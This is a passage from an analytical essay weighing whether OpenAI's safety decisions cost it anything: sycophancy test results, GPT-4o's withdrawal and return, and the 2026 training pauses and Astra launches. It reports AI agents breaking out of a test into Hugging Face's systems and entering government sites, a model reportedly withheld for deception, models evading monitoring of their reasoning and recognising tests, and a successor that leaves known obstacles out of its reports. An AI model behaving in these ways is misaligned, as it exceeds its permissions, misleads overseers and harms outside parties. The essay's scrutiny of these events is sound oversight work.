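| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

GPT-5.2 was a large improvement, especially on mental health. But in the self-harm conversations, the share of messages that broke the rules roughly tripled from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.3, from 2.4% to 7.6%, and GPT-5.5 didn't reverse the increase. VentureBeat reported at the time that GPT-5.3's safety card showed worse performance on self-harm. As with GPT-5.1, OpenAI disclosed an unfavorable test but launched the model anyway, citing better data from real users. Its live trials had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm. OpenAI may have been right, since the test's simulated users are deliberately hard to handle. Still, nobody outside the company has identified a launch that the new rule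 blocked.

Some of OpenAI's later system cards, including the GPT-5.1 addendum and the GPT-5.5 Instant card, no longer report a sycophancy score. The company may still run the test privately, and its newer tests, including those for emotional dependence, are arguably closer to the worst harms. But they don't fully replace the old test, because a chatbot can agree with a bad business plan without making anyone emotionally dependent.

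*FIGS* (2026), a later study by outside researchers, tested eight models on 390 scenarios designed to tempt them into sycophancy. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra failed 27.4% of them, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash failed 64.4%. Instructing GPT-6 Astra to put accuracy first cut its failure rate to 3.1%. But its failure rate on a separate set of scenarios, which tested whether it could give support when support was warranted, rose from 0.9% to 15.5%. These results support the experts who told Fortune (2025) just after the rollback that sycophancy was an industry-wide problem with no easy fix. Every developer therefore has to decide how much flattery to accept for the sake of warmth, and customers' preferences are bound to influence that decision.

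OpenAI seems to have done better on its smaller promises. Its release notes now describe changes in tone that it once might not have announced, and when it launched GPT-5.3 Instant, it acknowledged that the model's Japanese and Korean could sound stilted. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 partners tried the model before its release, though that isn't quite the same as opening a trial to volunteers.

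### GPT-4o's removal and return

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. It restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some of these subscribers needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

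OpenAI published test results in which GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as its replacement. A day later, it offered GPT-4o to paying users again.

There was a humane reason to restore the model, because suddenly losing a chatbot could upset the people most attached to it. But OpenAI didn't restore it for users on the free plan, and those who were attached to it presumably felt the loss too. This may have been because serving an old model to everyone would have been expensive, which is also a commercial reason.

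That October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that he said the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and that his message linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year. On November 12, OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. The company has since confirmed that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

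These months contain the strongest evidence in the episode for both readings. OpenAI knew from its April trial that a flattering chatbot brought people back more often, and it still trained GPT-5 to flatter less. A company that cared only about usage would have been less likely to do that, although the bad publicity also gave OpenAI a reason. When the correction proved unpopular, OpenAI restored the old model for its customers and made the next one warmer. The reversal was only partial, since GPT-5.1 Instant still did better than the first GPT-5 on mental health and emotional reliance. A warmer model also isn't necessarily more sycophantic, and users who find ChatGPT cold may switch to a chatbot that flatters them more. OpenAI's behavior looks most like that of a company with mixed motives, willing to lose some usage for safety but not as much as it lost with its first correction.

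OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though developers could still use it through the API. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day. That figure probably understates its popularity among the subscribers who could choose it. Even so, OpenAI had little to lose by retiring GPT-4o by then. Doing so would have been a much stronger sign of concern for safety in the fall, when the Raine family had already sued over the model and its admirers were still protesting. OpenAI could withdraw HH within days because hardly anyone wanted to keep it, but it took six months to withdraw GPT-4o for good because people wanted to keep that model.

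## Has OpenAI held back a model at a cost to itself?

Before 2026, OpenAI's restraint either cost it little or was hard to distinguish from product development. It had nothing to sell when it held back GPT-2. It spent much of the seven-month wait before GPT-4's release improving the model, and the adult mode it postponed in December 2025 was an extra feature. In the summer and fall of 2026, though, OpenAI interrupted work on its best models several times, and on September 28 it shelved a new flagship, GPT-6.1 Astra.

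| When (2026) | What OpenAI held back | For how long | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol, from customers without government clearance | The first part of the rollout | Some early sales |
| July and August | Some training of its newest models | Two weeks, but longer for the largest run, which restarted on August 28 | Progress on later models |
| August 7 | GPT-6 Astra | 27 days from the public warning to the launch | At most a few weeks of sales |
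| Late September | Training of its most advanced models | Under two weeks, until October 1 | Progress on later models |
| September 28 | GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra came out 50 days later | Seven weeks of sales of a new flagship |

The Trump administration asked for the limits on GPT-5.6 Sol. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported that customers needed the government's clearance before they could use the model. Almost any company in OpenAI's position would have agreed, whatever it thought about safety, so the limits are weak evidence of how cautious OpenAI itself is.

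### The Hugging Face breach and the first pause

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into Hugging Face's systems. The breach involved GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI didn't name and later deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach a week after it happened.

The company then paused some of its training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The pause covered reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models OpenAI meant to release. OpenAI also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters, and decided case by case what could resume.

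OpenAI wrote that the new security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring is a permanent part of that cost. The company estimates that monitoring a model takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI was short of computing power, so this is a continuing cost in CSET's sense. It is better evidence of sincerity than a two-week pause because the company has to keep giving up that computing power after the news coverage ends, though outsiders can't check that it does.

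The pause is weak evidence of concern for safety, because a company whose software has just broken into another company's systems has to secure its laboratory even if it cares only about lawsuits. OpenAI's decision to hold back its largest training run until August 28 is somewhat stronger evidence, since it had already resumed smaller runs by then and could have claimed that the problem was under control.

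In August, OpenAI also published a standard under which staff are supposed to pause work if they get an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary and can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. In the September incident that Robinson described, a model in training got around limits on its internet access, and someone stopped the run two and a half hours after the alert. If that alert was serious enough for the standard to apply, OpenAI missed the 30-minute limit by two hours.

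### How a model rated Critical qualified for release

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra, its next big model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company had reached this conclusion the night before and was pausing internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised more testing and security before any release. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this might be the first time a leading lab has publicly slowed a model over its hacking ability.

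OpenAI acted here before it had proof, which Brundage had feared it would stop doing. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published weeks later on September 1, confirmed the Critical rating. That rating means the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

Two days later OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. The rules allowed this, because a Critical rating requires stronger safeguards during development and before release but doesn't forbid a launch. OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It had to make that case for two dangers: people using Astra to attack others, and Astra doing something harmful that nobody had asked for.

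OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a big improvement, but attackers can try more than once. If ten attempts were independent, an attacker would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI had other defenses, including separate programs that screen conversations and tighter rules for suspicious accounts. Still, the refusals alone wouldn't justify releasing a model this capable.

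OpenAI tested whether Astra would exceed its instructions by giving it very hard tasks, modeled on the test that led to the Hugging Face breach, and planting tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that customers' versions have, went after those targets about half the time (56% in the September 1 account and 48% on the launch page), while Astra never did. OpenAI also added monitoring to the public version that could stop an agent mid-task.

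OpenAI also limited what it sold. According to its *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch version would review and patch code but refuse more advanced security work, and its safety checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate tasks. These limits cost OpenAI something, because security firms pay for the advanced work and customers dislike an agent that stops partway through a task. But OpenAI planned to loosen the security limits within weeks.

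OpenAI also disclosed on the launch page that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests that explicitly asked the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI said it took this seriously, but that Astra still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. The finding is awkward because monitoring was one of the safeguards that had qualified Astra for release.

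So OpenAI's rules slowed Astra but didn't stop it. The length of the delay is unclear because OpenAI hadn't announced an earlier launch date. Altman said in August that new models were still coming soon and that the training pause would affect later releases instead, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai's *OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026). The safety work may therefore have delayed GPT-6 Astra by less than the 27 days in the table.

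### The model that "didn't quite meet the bar"

About three weeks after the launch, OpenAI again paused training of its most advanced models. One of its research models had gained limited internet access it wasn't supposed to have, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also disclosed that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions, sometimes by entering government websites without authorization, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026).

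OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. To test the safeguards, it set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, OpenAI fixed them, and training resumed on October 1. The company also barred the models from the internet. It announced all this three weeks later, on October 23.

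Reuters reported that the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal defenses earlier in the year and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the groups hadn't verified this. By October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

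OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra during the second pause. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to weigh that ability against unauthorized behavior. Customers want an agent that doesn't give up easily, but the same persistence can lead it to work around a restriction. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cited a New York Times report that the model had also been deceptive. The Associated Press called the decision a delay, while Moon called it a cancellation. The next Astra that OpenAI released was GPT-6.2, so the decision turned out closer to a cancellation.

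This is the clearest case of an OpenAI safety check stopping a flagship launch. Critics thought the merger of the safety and research teams would make it harder for safety staff to block a product. Safety staff did help block one here, although a single case doesn't show that they could do it again with a less obvious problem.

OpenAI found GPT-6.1 Astra's problems through its own testing and didn't launch the model. This shows that its bar for release worked, but it isn't an example of learning from deployment. The decision is closer to what OpenAI did with GPT-2 in early 2019.

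The Hugging Face breach also happened in a test, and OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented it. Two of the company's most important safety lessons of 2026 came from internal tests. OpenAI could reply that it had already learned much from real use about what to test for, and it did say that it had strengthened its defenses against hacking with each launch since February. But in the explanation quoted by the Associated Press, Jain mentioned no lesson from customers.

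### How much did the restraint cost?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra for seven weeks but kept selling other models, so it gave up only the advantage the new model had over them. GPT-6 Astra stayed on the market at $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens. The system cards listed in OpenAI's *Deployment safety* include one for GPT-6.1 Terra, from its cheaper line of models, and October updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

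If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised OpenAI's revenue by 5% (an invented figure), 50 days without the model would have meant roughly $184 million in lost revenue. This estimate is based on OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was $6.7 billion, according to Yicai's summary of foreign press reports, or about $74 million a day. The lost revenue would equal only 1.5% of the $12.3 billion operating loss that OpenAI reportedly made in the same quarter.

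The true figure could be lower, because OpenAI was struggling to serve its existing customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that heavy use of Astra had led the company to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. A company that is turning customers away gains less from a new model, unless that model is cheaper to run.

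Losing ground to competitors could have cost OpenAI much more, because it had no comfortable lead. In OpenAI's own launch table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.7 on a general index of AI ability and GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2, though Astra led on many other tests. Constellation Research judged in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI's releases had already fallen behind its rivals' "breakneck pace." Yicai reported that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth, while Anthropic was bringing in more than $11.5 billion a quarter.

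At least one of OpenAI's competitors also slowed down, though. In August, Anthropic said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described the contrast with OpenAI as a bit of a role reversal. But by September 2, Anthropic had paused some training too, after its own agents broke into outside systems, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. That made OpenAI's August slowdown less of a competitive disadvantage, but OpenAI couldn't have counted on it. Anthropic also released a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, while OpenAI was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra; Willison (2026) wrote about the Anthropic model on October 7.

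Siddiqui, citing Bloomberg, reported that Altman had told staff about possibly coordinating a voluntary pause with rival labs. A joint pause might do more for safety than one lab stopping alone. But OpenAI would also give up much less, since nobody would overtake it, so proposing a joint pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than pausing alone.

The timing of the GPT-6.1 decision may also have hurt OpenAI. The company announced it the day before its annual conference for software developers on September 29, where Altman was due to give the main speech. That was a bad time to announce that its newest product wasn't good enough, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra at the conference.

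### Researchers or headlines?

Defenders of OpenAI can point out that its own researchers raised the concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its leaders had argued against haste before they withheld the model. On September 7, Willison quoted Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who thought the best argument for quickly training smarter models was the need to defend against other people's AI. But Pachocki warned that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". Such a warning is easy to make, but OpenAI acted on it within the month by withholding Astra.

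Skeptics can point out that executives from the AI companies were also due to meet President Trump in Washington on September 29, and that OpenAI was sending Brockman. Public alarm about AI agents had been growing for weeks, after resignations and warnings from former researchers. Having just held back a model would have been convenient for OpenAI when it met the president about AI safety.

Two facts make the timing less suspicious. The Wall Street Journal broke the story, so OpenAI may not have chosen when the public learned of it. The meeting also fell on the same day as the developer conference in San Francisco, so an announcement that helped OpenAI in Washington was bad for sales.

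Skeptics made a similar argument about August. TechSpot wondered how much a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced the slowdown. The threat can't explain OpenAI's first announcement that it was slowing Astra, because Sanders posted on August 10, three days after that announcement. It might have affected what OpenAI said on August 18, when it described the training pause.

In July, 394 employees signed a petition for an industry-wide slowdown. A defender can take this as evidence that the pressure for caution came from people who understood the models, while a skeptic can see the signers as one more group that OpenAI had to appease because they would be expensive to lose. On either reading, the petition makes it likely that OpenAI's leaders faced internal pressure to slow down well before the White House meeting.

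Other skeptics suspected that the pauses had nothing to do with safety. Yicai quoted social media users who called them fashionable marketing, or wondered whether "paused for safety" would become the standard excuse for a bad training run. Outsiders would find it hard to tell a real safety pause from an excuse. OpenAI did at least name a specific fault in GPT-6.1 Astra that made the product look bad, which would be an odd way to hide a disappointing model. But if the model was also mediocre, the company gave up less by withholding it.

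Outside pressure makes the decision weaker evidence of motive, even if OpenAI's reasons were sincere. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sincere company would have held back GPT-6.1 Astra 90% of the time, with or without outside pressure. With little outside pressure, a commercially motivated company might have done so 10% of the time, and a reader who started at even odds would end up 90% confident that OpenAI was sincere. In September 2026, when another incident could have brought new regulation or disrupted plans to sell shares to the public, the same commercially motivated company might have held the model back 50% of the time. The reader would then be only 64% confident.

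### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol, on November 17. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised better results from fewer tokens, so that customers could do more within their limits. The models' risk ratings were at least as high as before. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that both were rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biological and chemical dangers. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement.

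OpenAI again relied on safeguards to justify the release, and called them its strongest yet. At least one outside group, SecureBio, which studies biological risks, had time to test them. It received the model on October 26 and delivered its last findings on November 13, four days before the launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version that rarely refused one group of dangerous requests when OpenAI's external filters were switched off. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused all of them, and the versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout. The change was small, but outside testing prompted it before the public release.

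The results on honesty, the subject of the reported complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra, were less reassuring. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted the main findings of the new system card. The new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". For example, an agent might report that it had finished a job without mentioning a problem it had run into. The "Blocker Deception" section of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) presumably covers this behavior.

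That is a milder fault than taking unauthorized actions, and OpenAI disclosed it. But the company withheld one model partly over deception, if the New York Times report was right, and seven weeks later released another that was less candid in this respect than the model already on sale. The card's main comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much GPT-6.2 Astra improved on the version that had failed. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether OpenAI fixed the fault or decided it could accept a smaller one.

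Two other results make the reassuring scores harder to trust. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for reporting the self-improvement rating plainly, but he thought the company had no plan for the decline in monitoring. He also argued that similar alignment scores meant OpenAI was "losing ground", because tests become less reliable as models learn to recognize them.

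OpenAI had seen the same decline when it released GPT-6 Astra in September, and had called better monitoring a research priority. In November it launched a more capable model that was even harder to monitor. OpenAI had been willing to stop a launch when a model went beyond its instructions, but it did not stop this one even though a tool it uses to catch such models was gradually getting weaker.
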